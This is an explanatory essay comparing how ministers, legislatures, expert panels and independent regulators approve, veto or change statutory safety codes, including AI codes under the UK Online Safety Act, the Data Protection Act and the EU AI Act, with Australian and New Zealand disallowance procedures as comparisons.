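# Who approves a regulator's AI safety code: vetoes, consultation and the role of ministers

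## What a regulator's safety code is and who can have a say over it

A regulator issues a code of practice under a statute to describe how firms can meet duties that the statute states only in general terms. Britain has had codes for workplace safety since the 1970s and now has them for data protection and online platforms. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, provides for codes on general-purpose AI models. The regulator usually runs the drafting but seldom decides the final text alone. A minister may have to agree to the text, a chamber of the legislature may vote on it, or a panel of experts may have a right to a written answer. These arrangements determine who can delay or rewrite a safety rule after specialists have drafted it.

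### Why the detail goes into a code

The AI Act, for example, needs a code to complete it because Article 55 sets duties without listing the tests or the pass marks. The article, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

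Lawyers have long had an explanation for why a legislature might write a law this way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology regulation, takes it from the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. A specific rule, such as a speed limit, takes more work to write than a broad duty, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, because the lawmaker has to settle its content in advance. The broad duty takes more work to apply, because advisers and enforcers have to settle its content later. When the technology changes quickly, a lawmaker who writes specific rules has to redo that work again and again. A code partly avoids this problem by keeping the broad duty in the statute and putting the specific rules in a document that the regulator can revise without a new Act.

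*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, start with high-level principles under close oversight and move towards specific rules as regulators learn more. Its stated assumptions include, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. It also assumes that regulators are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules. That last assumption weakens the case for having the regulator write a detailed code straight away, and it helps explain why industry often has a large part in the drafting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes industry having such a role in both the codes and the technical standards of the AI Act.

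Sometimes the reason is more mundane. General-purpose AI entered the AI Act late in the negotiations, which left the provisions on it underspecified, according to the same paper. In Britain, the minister Ian Murray wrote to a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that his regulations requiring a data protection code on AI did not define AI because there was no agreed definition, and that leaving it out let the regulator use its discretion. His explanation is reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026).

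### Four degrees of legal effect

"Code" covers documents of very different force, and the differences matter to anyone deciding how much control to keep over one.

The weakest is advice. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom must publish guidance on several subjects, including examples of content harmful to children. The provisions on this guidance, in the chapter that opens with *Codes of practice about duties*, set no penalty for ignoring it. Ofcom consults before publishing most of the guidance, and neither the minister nor Parliament has to approve it.

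A code can also be evidence that a court must consider. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, departing from a code issued under section 125(4) does not in itself make anyone liable, but a court and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, must take any relevant provision of the code into account. Murray's letter called such codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), expects the coming AI code to have this effect and calls it a materially different order of obligation from non-binding guidance. Both descriptions are fair, because a firm that departs from the code breaks no law by doing so but may have to explain its departure to a judge.

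Failing to follow a safety code can shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, if prosecutors prove that a defendant failed to follow a relevant provision of an approved code, the court takes the matter as proved unless the defendant shows that they complied with the law in some other way.

Under the deemed compliance rule in section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a platform counts as complying with a safety duty if it takes the measures that the code recommends for that duty and that are relevant to its service, regardless of the results. It may choose other measures instead, but it must then pay particular regard to users' free expression and privacy, and it loses the automatic protection. The EU has a weaker version, the presumption of conformity, under which a product that meets a harmonised European standard counts as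 meeting the law until someone shows otherwise. Developers may rely on the EU code for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance, but it carries no such presumption.

A binding standard is at the top, and a firm that ignores it breaks the law. British health and safety regulations are an example. The minister makes them, and breaching them is a criminal offence. The AI Act provides for a similar instrument as a fallback. If the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, finds a code inadequate, the European Commission may impose common rules through an implementing act, which it makes under the control of a committee of member states.

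### From first draft to amendment

Ofcom's codes pass through nearly every stage that a code can have, so they make a convenient route to follow.

Someone other than the regulator can decide that there should be a code. The Online Safety Act itself requires Ofcom to write codes. Ministers made regulations requiring the data protection code on AI, and these took effect on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). Ofcom then drafts its own codes, while the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, can also approve a code that somebody else has written.

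While drafting a code, Ofcom must consult thirteen categories of people and bodies, including the minister, representatives of platforms and users, the Information Commissioner, and experts in public health and emerging technology. For codes on illegal content, it must also consult experts in criminal law enforcement and national security. The usual American equivalent is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and anyone can respond. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that criteria for certifying AI models would probably fall under that procedure, although exemptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies might well apply.

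Ofcom then submits the draft to the minister. The Act gave Ofcom 18 months to do this for the main first codes, with one possible extension of up to a year. The minister must formally present ("lay") the draft before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, unless the minister intends to order changes. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom must issue the code in the form that Parliament saw, and it comes into force 21 days later.

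Under section 51 of the Act, most of the main safety duties on platforms began only when the first code on each duty came into force, so a delay to a code also delayed the duties it covered. Under data protection law, by contrast, organisations already owe the duties that the AI code will explain. If that code is late, they have the same obligations but less help interpreting them.

Amendments generally go through the same process as a new code. Ofcom can skip consultation and the parliamentary stage for a minor change, but only if the minister agrees that the change is minor. Ofcom can withdraw a code on its own, whereas the Health and Safety Executive needs the minister's consent to withdraw one.

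### The outside roles and who holds them

A body with a right to be consulted can make the regulator seek and consider its views. It cannot make the regulator follow them.

A recommendation power goes further, because its holder can propose changes that the regulator must answer but may decline. Expert panels tend to have this role. Under section 124B of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner must publish a draft code and set up a panel of subject experts and people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives. If the panel reports on time and the Commissioner rejects one of its recommendations, the Commissioner must publish an explanation. But the Commissioner picks the panel's members, and ministers have removed national security from the panel's remit for the AI code.

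A direction power lets a minister order the regulator to change a draft code. The minister can give Ofcom such an order only on listed grounds, such as national security or public safety, and Ofcom must comply. An approval power means the code cannot be issued until a named person or body agrees. The Health and Safety Executive, for instance, cannot approve a code without the minister's consent. Sometimes the minister has neither power. Under section 125 of the Data Protection Act, *Approval of codes prepared under sections 121 to 124A*, the minister receives the Commissioner's final text and must lay it before Parliament, and the section has no provision for changing it.

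Legislatures mostly act by vote. Under the negative procedure, a code goes ahead unless a chamber votes against it within a set time. Under the affirmative procedure, it goes ahead only if the legislature votes for it. Australia and New Zealand also have disallowance, a power to cancel a legal instrument after it is made. "Legislative veto" often means any power of a legislature to block a rule, but American lawyers use the term only for a power to do so without passing a new statute.

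Some governments also have a central office that checks drafts from across the administration for cost or consistency with policy. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews significant federal rules and can return a draft to the agency that wrote it.

All of these roles assume that the regulator is somewhat separate from the people checking it. An independent regulator is a public body with its own statutory powers. Ministers cannot instruct its leaders on individual decisions or dismiss them for disagreeing. Independence comes in degrees, and Ofcom is still independent in the ordinary sense even though a minister can direct changes to its codes. Many bodies that make rules for AI do not have this independence at all. The European Commission (2024) set up the EU's AI Office inside one of its own departments, and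 the AI Act defines references to the Office as references to the Commission, in a clause reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. Approval by the Commission would therefore be approval by the same institution. The AI Board, which represents the member states, provides an outside opinion, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of it when assessing whether a code is adequate.

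### An invented code on dangerous capabilities

Suppose a country passes a law requiring developers of frontier models to take reasonable steps against catastrophic misuse. Its regulator drafts a code, and developers who follow the code are deemed to comply with the law. The code requires a developer to test, before releasing a model, whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon and whether it can break into a power company's network on its own. An outside laboratory must repeat the tests. If the results exceed a danger threshold, the developer must hold the model back until its safeguards work.

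The table takes each power on its own, though real laws usually combine several.

| Outside power | What its holder could do to the code | If the holder does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | Argue for a different threshold, which the regulator may refuse | The code goes ahead |
| Recommendation | Propose another test, say for models that hide their abilities; the regulator adopts it or explains why not | The code goes ahead |
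| Direction | Order the regulator to drop the outside laboratory | The code goes ahead as drafted |
| Approval | Refuse consent | The code never appears |
| Central review with a power to return drafts | Send the code back for a new estimate of its costs | The code waits, if the law requires clearance |
| Negative procedure | Vote the code down | The code goes ahead after the deadline |
| Affirmative procedure | Decline to pass it | The code never appears |
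| Disallowance | Cancel the code after developers have started testing under it | The code stays in force |

The legislature's powers are less precise than the table suggests. Under a simple negative or affirmative vote, a chamber that objects only to the sentence about the outside laboratory cannot strike it out. It has to accept or reject the whole code. If it rejects the code, the regulator has to guess which changes would satisfy it. A minister whose consent the regulator needs can press for a specific change even without a formal power to amend, by letting the regulator know that they would consent if the threshold were raised.

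If the country copied the British wording for its direction power, the minister could not require the code to include a particular measure, such as a specific extra test. However, the wording does not bar the minister from ordering a measure removed.

The effect of blocking a code on developers depends on when the statute brings their duty into force. If the duty already applies, a developer without a code must still take reasonable steps and work out for itself what those are. If the duty starts only with the first code, as in section 51 of the Online Safety Act, the statute does not stop a developer from releasing an untested model until a first code is approved.

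## The case for letting the legislature reject a code

Supporters of letting legislators reject a code argue that it is law in practice for small firms, so elected members should be able to refuse it. A platform that follows Ofcom's code counts as having met its duty, but one that does something else must record which recommended measures it has not taken and explain what it did instead and how that meets the duty, according to a British government memorandum on the Online Safety Bill published by the UK Parliament. A small forum with no lawyers has little reason to take on that work, so it is likely to follow the code.

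Deemed compliance also prevents the regulator from enforcing the duty against a firm that follows a code, even if the code's requirements are too weak. The people the duty protects therefore have as much at stake in the text as the firms do, but they are less likely to employ anyone to read consultation papers.

Peers made the democratic case at length in 2023, while the Bill was in the House of Lords. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, put it most bluntly in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Report (3rd Day)* (2023). If Ofcom's decisions forced Wikipedia to close its minority-language sites, he said, it would be no use for the public to write to the minister, who would have had no say, or to their MPs, who could only badger the minister. He wanted somebody accountable to voters to take such decisions and Parliament to scrutinise them.

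Lord Bethell, a former health minister, had a more mixed view, recorded in Hansard's *Committee (8th Day)* (2023). He had been glad he could not interfere with the medicines regulator, because ministers are poor judges of whether a drug is safe and works. But he thought Parliament should set the thresholds for age checks on pornography, since they would apply to the whole population. He also warned that a regulator taking on very powerful companies would be isolated without Parliament behind it, which implies that a parliamentary vote partly helps the regulator.

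The government did not accept that the codes were law. In its memorandum, it argued that they impose no new duties, that firms may take other measures, and that Parliament would already have debated the principles and limits Ofcom must observe when it writes a code. For these reasons, and because of the long consultation, ministers thought the negative procedure was enough. Some peers wanted to make the codes binding, and UK Parliament's *Eighth Marshalled List of Amendments* includes proposals from Lord Russell of Liverpool and others to change "recommended" measures to "required" ones. The Act still uses "recommended", so the government is right about the codes' legal form, and the case for a vote has to rest on their practical effect.

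### Baroness Stowell's amendment

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, made the best-known attempt to give Parliament more power over the codes. At the time, the Online Safety Bill would have let the minister direct Ofcom to change most draft codes "for reasons of public policy". In January 2023 Stowell wrote to the minister, Michelle Donelan, on the committee's behalf. Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), a briefing for peers, quotes the letter. The committee wanted the minister to send Ofcom published observations instead of orders, which Ofcom would consider but not have to follow. If Ofcom changed a draft in response, the code would need an affirmative vote in Parliament.

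Her Amendment 120 would have put the last part of this into the Bill by replacing "negative" with "affirmative". Parliament would have had to vote on a code only if the minister had changed it. Other drafts would still have gone through unless a House objected. The distinction makes sense because Ofcom consults openly on its own drafts, whereas a minister could have reshaped a code in private, through what Stowell called an infinite form of ping-pong with the regulator. Another of her amendments would have limited the minister and Ofcom to two exchanges of letters.

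Lord Parkinson replied for the government in May 2023 that the Bill already required an affirmative vote on codes that a minister had changed for reasons of public policy. He said it used the negative procedure only for codes on terrorism or child sexual abuse that a minister had changed for national security or public safety, because these codes might need amending quickly to protect people.

Speed is a weaker reason for choosing the negative procedure than it seems. Under section 45 of the Act, in *Codes of practice about duties*, a code under the negative procedure must wait 40 days even if nobody objects. A code under the affirmative procedure has no minimum wait, so both Houses could approve an urgent one within days if they made time for it. The negative procedure does offer certainty, because the code needs no debate and so a crowded timetable cannot delay it.

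The Act kept Parkinson's distinction, but ministers made concessions on the direction power. In September 2023, Stowell thanked the government for changes that made use of the power more transparent (Hansard, 2023).

### The forty days

A code can wait with the minister before Parliament sees it. The Online Safety Act requires the minister to lay Ofcom's draft promptly, but section 125 of the Data Protection Act (*Approval of codes prepared under sections 121 to 124A*) sets no deadline for laying the Information Commissioner's code. Baroness Kidron, who had worked on codes for three years, told the Lords that the time a department took to respond to the regulator had been a source of power and an opening for lobbyists. She said none of the amendments before the House quite dealt with this problem.

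The 40 days start on the day the minister lays the text, or on the later day if the two Houses receive it on different days. Ordinary weekends count. The count pauses while Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued between sessions, and while both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. It continues if only one House is adjourned.

Suppose a minister lays a code in both Houses on 1 July, and both are away from 22 July to 31 August. Twenty-one days count before the recess and 19 after it, so the 40-day period ends on 19 September. If the regulator issues the code the next day, the 21 days before it takes effect end on 10 October, which is the 102nd day, counting 1 July as the first. Without the recess, the same steps would take 61 days.

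Parliament gave the unelected House of Lords the same power to reject a code as the House of Commons, and neither house can overrule the other. An argument based on members being elected therefore supports only the Commons' power.

The two Acts differ on what follows a rejection. Ofcom must always prepare another draft, and it must consult again because the section it drafts under requires consultation. This applies even if the House objected to only one paragraph. The Information Commissioner must prepare another version only if the rejected code was new. If the code would have replaced or amended an existing one, the Commissioner can choose whether to try again, and the old code can stay in place.

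Under the negative procedure, a House cannot amend a code because each Act gives effect only to a resolution not to approve the text. If a House voted for different wording, nobody would have the power to issue the resulting document. This keeps the regulator as the author, which is sensible if the consultation and the technical evidence are the reasons for trusting the code. A House cannot amend a code under the affirmative procedure either. Carnegie UK Trust's *The role of the state* makes the same point about ministers' regulations under the Bill, noting that the affirmative procedure gives Parliament less freedom over the text than it has over a bill.

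### Cancelling a code after it is made

Under a disallowance procedure, a code may already be in force when the legislature considers it, which reverses the British order. Australia's Legislation Act 2003 requires the government to table a legislative instrument in each House within six sitting days of its registration. Members then have 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow all of it or a single provision. If the House passes the motion, the instrument or provision ceases to have effect. The same happens if the motion is still unresolved 15 sitting days after the notice, so the government cannot save an instrument by delaying the debate. The regulator then cannot make the same rule again for six months unless the House agrees. The procedure applies only to legislative instruments, including the standards that Australia's eSafety Commissioner writes for online services.

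New Zealand's single chamber has a broader power. Section 116 of the *Legislation Act 2019*, as copied on the free legal database NZLII, lets the House of Representatives disallow any secondary legislation, or any provision of it, and sets no deadline. Section 117 has a default like Australia's, but only for motions from members of the committee that reviews secondary legislation. If one of them gives notice and the House has not dealt with the motion by the end of the 21st sitting day, the legislation lapses. Section 119 goes further than anything in the British procedure, because it lets the House amend or replace secondary legislation by resolution.

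The New Zealand House of Representatives has used the power to remove part of an instrument. In June 2025, its *Resolution for Disallowance of Provisions in Professional Examinations in Law Regulations 2008* (2025) cancelled two provisions of the rules on law examinations, one of them part of a definition of "Tikanga Māori Requirements", and left the rest in force.

New Zealand's House of Representatives can disallow a privacy code, according to the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Privacy and dealing with information about people*, but the code doesn't need a minister's consent. The Privacy Act 2020, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, lets the Privacy Commissioner issue a code after giving public notice and considering submissions. These codes have more force than Ofcom's. They can modify the privacy principles in the Act itself, and people can enforce them through complaints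 to the Commissioner and proceedings in the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to the same guidance.

The Privacy Commissioner used this power on 21 July 2025 to issue the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code*, which regulates biometric processing. This includes identifying people from their faces, voices or ways of walking. The code came into force on 3 November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. In March 2026 the Commissioner amended the code to reflect a new privacy principle, and the amended version has applied since 1 May. These rules became binding without a vote, although the House could have cancelled any of them and still can.

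A business that spent the nine-month grace period rebuilding its cameras and databases knew that the House could still cancel the rule requiring the work. A British platform does not have this problem, because once the 40 days are over Parliament has no further say on that text unless it passes a new Act. However, the platform and the people the code protects have to wait longer for the code to take effect. New Zealand's sequence looks better for an urgent danger, particularly since the Commissioner can also issue a temporary code, lasting up to a year, without the usual 28-day wait before it takes effect. The British sequence is easier to defend for a rule that requires expensive and irreversible investment.

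### The European veto over the computing threshold

The European Union also has a legislative veto. It applies to delegated acts, which the Commission makes to supplement or amend the less essential parts of a law, but not to the code for general-purpose AI.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the threshold of 10^25 computing operations when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments. Either body then has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects in that time, or if both tell the Commission before then that they will not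 object.

Suppose the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Models trained with computing power between those figures would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Parliament could block the change if a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, voted against it, so absences would in effect help the Commission. The Council could block it by qualified majority. Neither could change the figure to 3 × 10^25 instead. But either can revoke the Commission's power to make such acts altogether, which is a stronger threat than a House of the British Parliament has. The power runs for five years at a time, from August 2024, and either body can prevent its renewal.

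Neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto the Commission's adequacy assessment of the code or the common rules the Commission may impose if a code proves inadequate, because these are not delegated acts. The EU's legislators therefore kept a veto over which models are presumed to face the heaviest duties, but not over the document that describes how to carry out those duties. If the argument from practical effect is right, that document matters more to a developer's daily work.

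### Expertise, time and the all-or-nothing vote

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who had run a company that Ofcom regulated, objected to Moylan's whole approach. She said that, if he were right, ministers would take every decision and Parliament would scrutinise it, which is not how Britain runs the technical side of physical health and safety. Her comparison is only partly right, because although neither House votes on an approved workplace safety code, a minister has to consent to it.

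She has a point about expertise, though, because few members of any legislature could say whether a test for dangerous capabilities has the right pass mark. Supporters of a veto can reply that refusing a code takes less knowledge than writing one. A member who couldn't propose a better test can still read the consultation responses and ask why the regulator dismissed the most serious ones.

Committees can do much of that reading. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for Labour, thought the ordinary procedures had often been "merely a rubber-stamping" of significant policy changes. His Amendment 110 would have stopped a code from going ahead until a select committee had examined and reported on the draft, and the House had then either debated the report or let six weeks pass. Stowell, who wanted more oversight herself, thought this too cumbersome and likely to cause delay. Parkinson called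 the process in a companion amendment open-ended, and added that committees could already examine whatever they liked. The weakness in Amendment 110 was its lack of a deadline for the committee's own work. Requiring the committee to report within the existing 40 days would have removed most of the delay.

New Zealand has had a committee of this kind since the 1980s. Chauvel (2019) describes a regulations review committee with its own small secretariat and, by convention, a chair from an opposition party. It can draw the House's attention to a regulation on grounds well beyond whether the maker had the legal power to make it. If the House ignores a motion from one of the committee's members, the motion succeeds by default, which gives ministers a reason to take the committee seriously. Ordinary British select committees have no comparable power over Ofcom's codes.

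Members can also put their reasons on the record without blocking a code. In October 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked the Lords to regret Ofcom's code on protecting children from harmful search results. In his motion, recorded in Hansard's *Motion to Regret* (2025), he complained of regulatory gaps, accessibility problems and a consultation that had not adequately dealt with feedback from civil society and victims' groups. The Lords committee that examines secondary legislation had already drawn special attention to the code. A regulator can learn more from such a motion than from a bare vote to reject. But it does not have to act on it, and Clement-Jones began his speech by regretting how late the debate was.

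Baroness Fox of Buckley objected most strongly to the all-or-nothing vote. She opposed putting limits on free expression in secondary legislation that members could not amend, and on which their challenges were often no more than "rhetorical whinges". New Zealand shows that a legislature can give itself more precise powers than outright rejection. Those powers carry a risk where firms that follow a code are deemed to comply with their legal duties. If a House could strike out the most expensive measure and leave the rest, firms could do less and keep the same legal protection. A House that can only reject the whole code cannot lower the standard in this way, although it can leave firms without a code.

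The remaining reply is to require an affirmative vote only for major codes. That would guarantee a debate on those codes and leave routine updates to the negative procedure. The difficulty is deciding which codes are major. Stowell's test, whether a minister had tried to change the draft, is easy to apply but misses a far-reaching code that the minister likes. A test based on legal effect would catch more of these, for instance by covering any first code that brings deemed compliance. But if a House never got round to voting on such a code, it could not take effect. Under a law like the Online Safety Act, where the main duties don't take effect until the first code does, the firms that most disliked those duties would have an interest in keeping the vote off the timetable.

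## The case for letting ministers approve or change a code

Under British procedures, a House of Parliament must accept or reject a code as a whole, but a minister can read a draft in private, object to one paragraph and agree to the rest. Supporters of ministerial control add that ministers answer to Parliament for their decisions. An MP who thinks a safety code is too weak can question the minister in the Commons, and the Commons can vote the government out. MPs can call the head of Ofcom before a committee, but they cannot vote to remove that person.

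Ministers also see intelligence reports and diplomatic messages that a regulator usually doesn't. Suppose Ofcom's draft code on terrorism recommends a way of detecting recruitment videos, and an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group has learned to evade it. The agency may be willing to tell the minister but not to say so in a consultation response. But Ofcom must already consult national security experts on its illegal content codes, so the minister is better informed only about things those experts know and cannot pass on. Giving more of Ofcom's staff security clearance would reduce this advantage further.

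Another argument is that voters will hold ministers responsible for the rules anyway, so ministers should have some control over them. When people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent, Ofcom admitted that limits in the Online Safety Act left it without the power to deal with the problem, as Yan reported in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (2026). Ministers had to promise a remedy. But fear of blame can also lead a minister to order a change just to appear active, or to delay a draft that might upset people before an election.

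### Consent under the 1974 Act

Britain has an older version of this power in section 16 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. As it stood in *Health, Safety and Welfare in connection with Work* (2014), the section bars the Health and Safety Executive from approving a code "without the consent of the Secretary of State". The Executive also needs consent to approve a revision. Before seeking consent, it must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, and any others the minister adds.

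Section 16 does not restrict the minister's reasons for refusing a code. A minister could refuse a scaffolding code because the evidence was poor or because builders had complained about the cost. The section sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the minister to explain a refusal. By contrast, a minister who rejects a draft equality code must give the equality regulator written reasons. Parliament does not vote on the section 16 code.

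Consent is hard to defend on grounds of accountability because MPs cannot question a minister about a refusal they have never heard of. The Executive could tell them, but it may be reluctant to, since it has to go on working with the same minister. Consent at least leaves the drafting to specialists, because a minister who wants different wording has to persuade the Executive to propose it. If they cannot agree, the old code stays in place or, if there is none, employers have to work out for themselves how to meet duties they already owe.

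### The dispute over "public policy"

The government's draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 would have let a minister direct Ofcom to change a draft code so that it reflected government policy. In December 2021, a committee of both Houses recommended removing this power, which it said interfered too much with Ofcom's independence. The Bill that ministers introduced in March 2022 kept the power but changed the ground for using it to "reasons of public policy".

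That wording hardly limited the minister, since a government can describe almost anything as public policy. Carnegie UK, the foundation whose researchers had developed the duty of care behind the Bill, objected that the power undermined Ofcom's independence. It was particularly concerned because Ofcom would be regulating speech, and democracies normally keep speech regulators at a distance from the government. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee shared this concern when it asked in January 2023 that the minister publish observations instead of giving orders.

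By then the government had already promised, in July 2022, to use the power only in exceptional circumstances and to replace "public policy" with a list of reasons: national security, public safety, public health, international relations and obligations, economic policy, and burdens on business. The economic reasons would have let a minister soften a code simply because platforms found it expensive.

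In July 2023, during the Bill's report stage in the Lords, the government again narrowed ministers' power to order changes to a code. The Act does not let them order a change on grounds of economic policy or burdens on business. A minister who thinks a code costs too much can still say so when Ofcom consults.

### What section 44 allows

Section 44 of the Act, in *Codes of practice about duties*, applies different tests to different codes. Section 45 sets out how Parliament must deal with the changed draft.

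| Code | Minister's reason for the change | Must the reason be exceptional? | Procedure in Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | Complying with an international obligation | No | Affirmative |
| Any except terrorism and child sexual abuse | National security, public safety, public health or foreign relations | Yes | Affirmative |
| Terrorism or child sexual abuse | Public health or foreign relations | Yes | Affirmative |
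| Terrorism or child sexual abuse | National security or public safety | No | Negative |

The section does not define "exceptional reasons", and the minister only has to believe that such reasons require the change. A court hearing a challenge would therefore probably ask whether the minister held that belief honestly and rationally, rather than decide for itself how exceptional the reasons were.

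Foreign relations is the ground a minister could interpret most broadly. Yan reports that American politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, criticised Britain's age checks for pornography because of how they would restrict American technology companies. If such a complaint grew into a serious dispute with Washington, a minister might argue that it was an exceptional matter of foreign relations. The minister could then intervene over costs to business, a ground the government removed from its list in 2023, because a foreign government had complained about them.

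The Act stops a minister from ordering Ofcom to add a particular measure to a code, but not from ordering it to remove one, so a minister can weaken a code more precisely than strengthen it. To strengthen a code, the minister could presumably order Ofcom to deal more firmly with some risk and let it choose the method.

The minister must normally give reasons for a direction, publish it and lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. If the minister considers that doing so would harm national security, public safety or relations with another government, the minister may keep both the direction and the reasons secret, but must disclose in a published notice that a direction exists, what kind of code it concerns and why the text is secret. Ofcom's own exemption covers only the details of the direction, so it must still publish an account of how it revised the draft in response,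 and MPs could learn what had changed without learning why.

The Act omits Baroness Stowell's proposed limit of two exchanges between the minister and Ofcom. The minister can issue further directions on the same draft, each for one of the permitted reasons, and the draft goes to Parliament only when the minister is satisfied that it needs no more changes. The Act also sets no general deadline for a first direction. The duty to lay a draft promptly does not apply while the minister intends to give a direction, so a minister with a permitted reason who was slow to act could delay a code for months.

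The minister can also require Ofcom to review a terrorism or child sexual abuse code already in force, for reasons of national security or public safety. If Ofcom concludes that the code needs no changes, it must send the minister a statement explaining why. The minister then has 45 days to overrule that conclusion and order changes, again only for those reasons.

Schedule 4 to the Act sets out the online safety objectives for the codes, and section 42 refers to the minister's power to revise those objectives by regulations. This power has attracted less argument, but it also gives ministers influence over the codes. Although they cannot dictate a measure, they can change the aims that Ofcom's measures must serve.

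### Which changes escape an affirmative vote

Most changes that a minister directs Ofcom to make need the approval of both Houses. This answers part of the objection to ministerial control, because the minister has to defend the changes in public and win two votes. The government can usually rely on its majority in the Commons but often has none in the Lords.

Neither House can vote to restore Ofcom's original text. If either refuses the changed draft, Ofcom could consult again on its original wording and resubmit it, but the minister could then direct the same change. Members who prefer Ofcom's version therefore have to accept a delay without being sure of getting that version.

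Changes to terrorism and child sexual abuse codes for national security or public safety do not need the affirmative vote, even when they follow a review. A minister is also most likely to keep the directions for these changes secret. A terrorism code could therefore change under a secret direction and take effect without a debate, unless a member of either House secured one within the 40 days. Members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can already read classified material. Showing them the direction would let someone outside the government test the reasons for it, and need not delay the code.

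### The Treasury's abandoned power

In 2022 ministers sought a similar power over financial regulation, then dropped the plan. Brexit was transferring a large body of detailed rules to British regulators, chiefly the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England). The Treasury planned to use the Financial Services and Markets Bill to give itself the power to direct the regulators to make, amend or revoke rules on matters of significant public interest.

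Supporters of the power argued that the regulators were gaining authority that elected legislators had held over an industry on which the whole economy depended. They thought an elected government should have the last word in the few cases that mattered most. Some also hoped ministers would push the regulators to use Britain's new freedom from EU rules more quickly.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, objected that the power would damage the regulators' independence and London's reputation abroad. Sam Woods, who ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, warned that financial rules would change with the politics of the government, becoming weaker under some and harsher under others. The power was intended to make the City more competitive, but on this view it would have made it less so, because international firms value rules they expect to last.

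The government dropped the plan in November 2022 and relied on the Bill's other measures for holding the regulators to account. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 lets the Treasury require a regulator to review its rules, but the regulator decides whether to change them. The government also proposed a ministerial veto over data protection codes in the same period, but that did not become law either.

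Only part of the regulators' case applies to safety codes. A bank that stops trusting British rules can do some of its business from another country, but the Online Safety Act covers platforms based abroad if they have sufficient links with the United Kingdom, so a platform can avoid the codes only by giving up its British users. Woods's point about changes of government does apply, because a firm may put off building a costly safety system until after an election if the next minister might order Ofcom to drop the measure that requires it.

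### Ministers writing the rules themselves

A government that wants control can skip the regulator's draft and make the rules itself. British ministers took such a power over AI in the spring of 2026. The Online Safety Act already covered chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with one another, but not those that answer only from their underlying model and have no sharing features. This gap was smaller than it seemed from the political argument about it. According to *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to its consultation on children's lives online, the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most.

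Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the minister amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations, except the definition of harm. The regulations must be intended to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit serious offences that the Online Safety Act lists as priorities. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect.

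In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the UK government said it wanted to act quickly after consulting, without waiting for another suitable bill. It argued that it could not yet put detailed duties into the Act because it lacked evidence about which measures would work. It also said chatbots might need their own duties because they operate differently from search engines and social media. The memorandum described the ministers' power as constrained and predictable, since the duties they imposed would match or resemble existing ones.

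The power also affects who approves a code. Regulations may authorise Ofcom to write codes for AI services. The power applies to "any provision" of the Online Safety Act, including sections 43 to 45, which set out how Ofcom's codes reach Parliament. Ministers could in principle create a different approval process for AI codes if they could connect it to reducing the risks that the power covers. Parliament would have to approve the new process, but its say over AI codes would then be limited to what that process allowed.

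Ministers have sought such a power in another bill, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which covers the security of computer networks. One provision would let the minister use regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for a code of practice. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove it, following a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers.

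### The objections to the AI power

The fullest case against the AI power is England and Fox's *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* (2026), written for the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament. They pointed out that the clause lists duties that the regulations "include", so ministers are not limited to those duties. Ministers could also create criminal offences or impose fees. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had noted that new offences might apply to users as well as companies, for instance if they possess an AI tool designed to generate illegal content.

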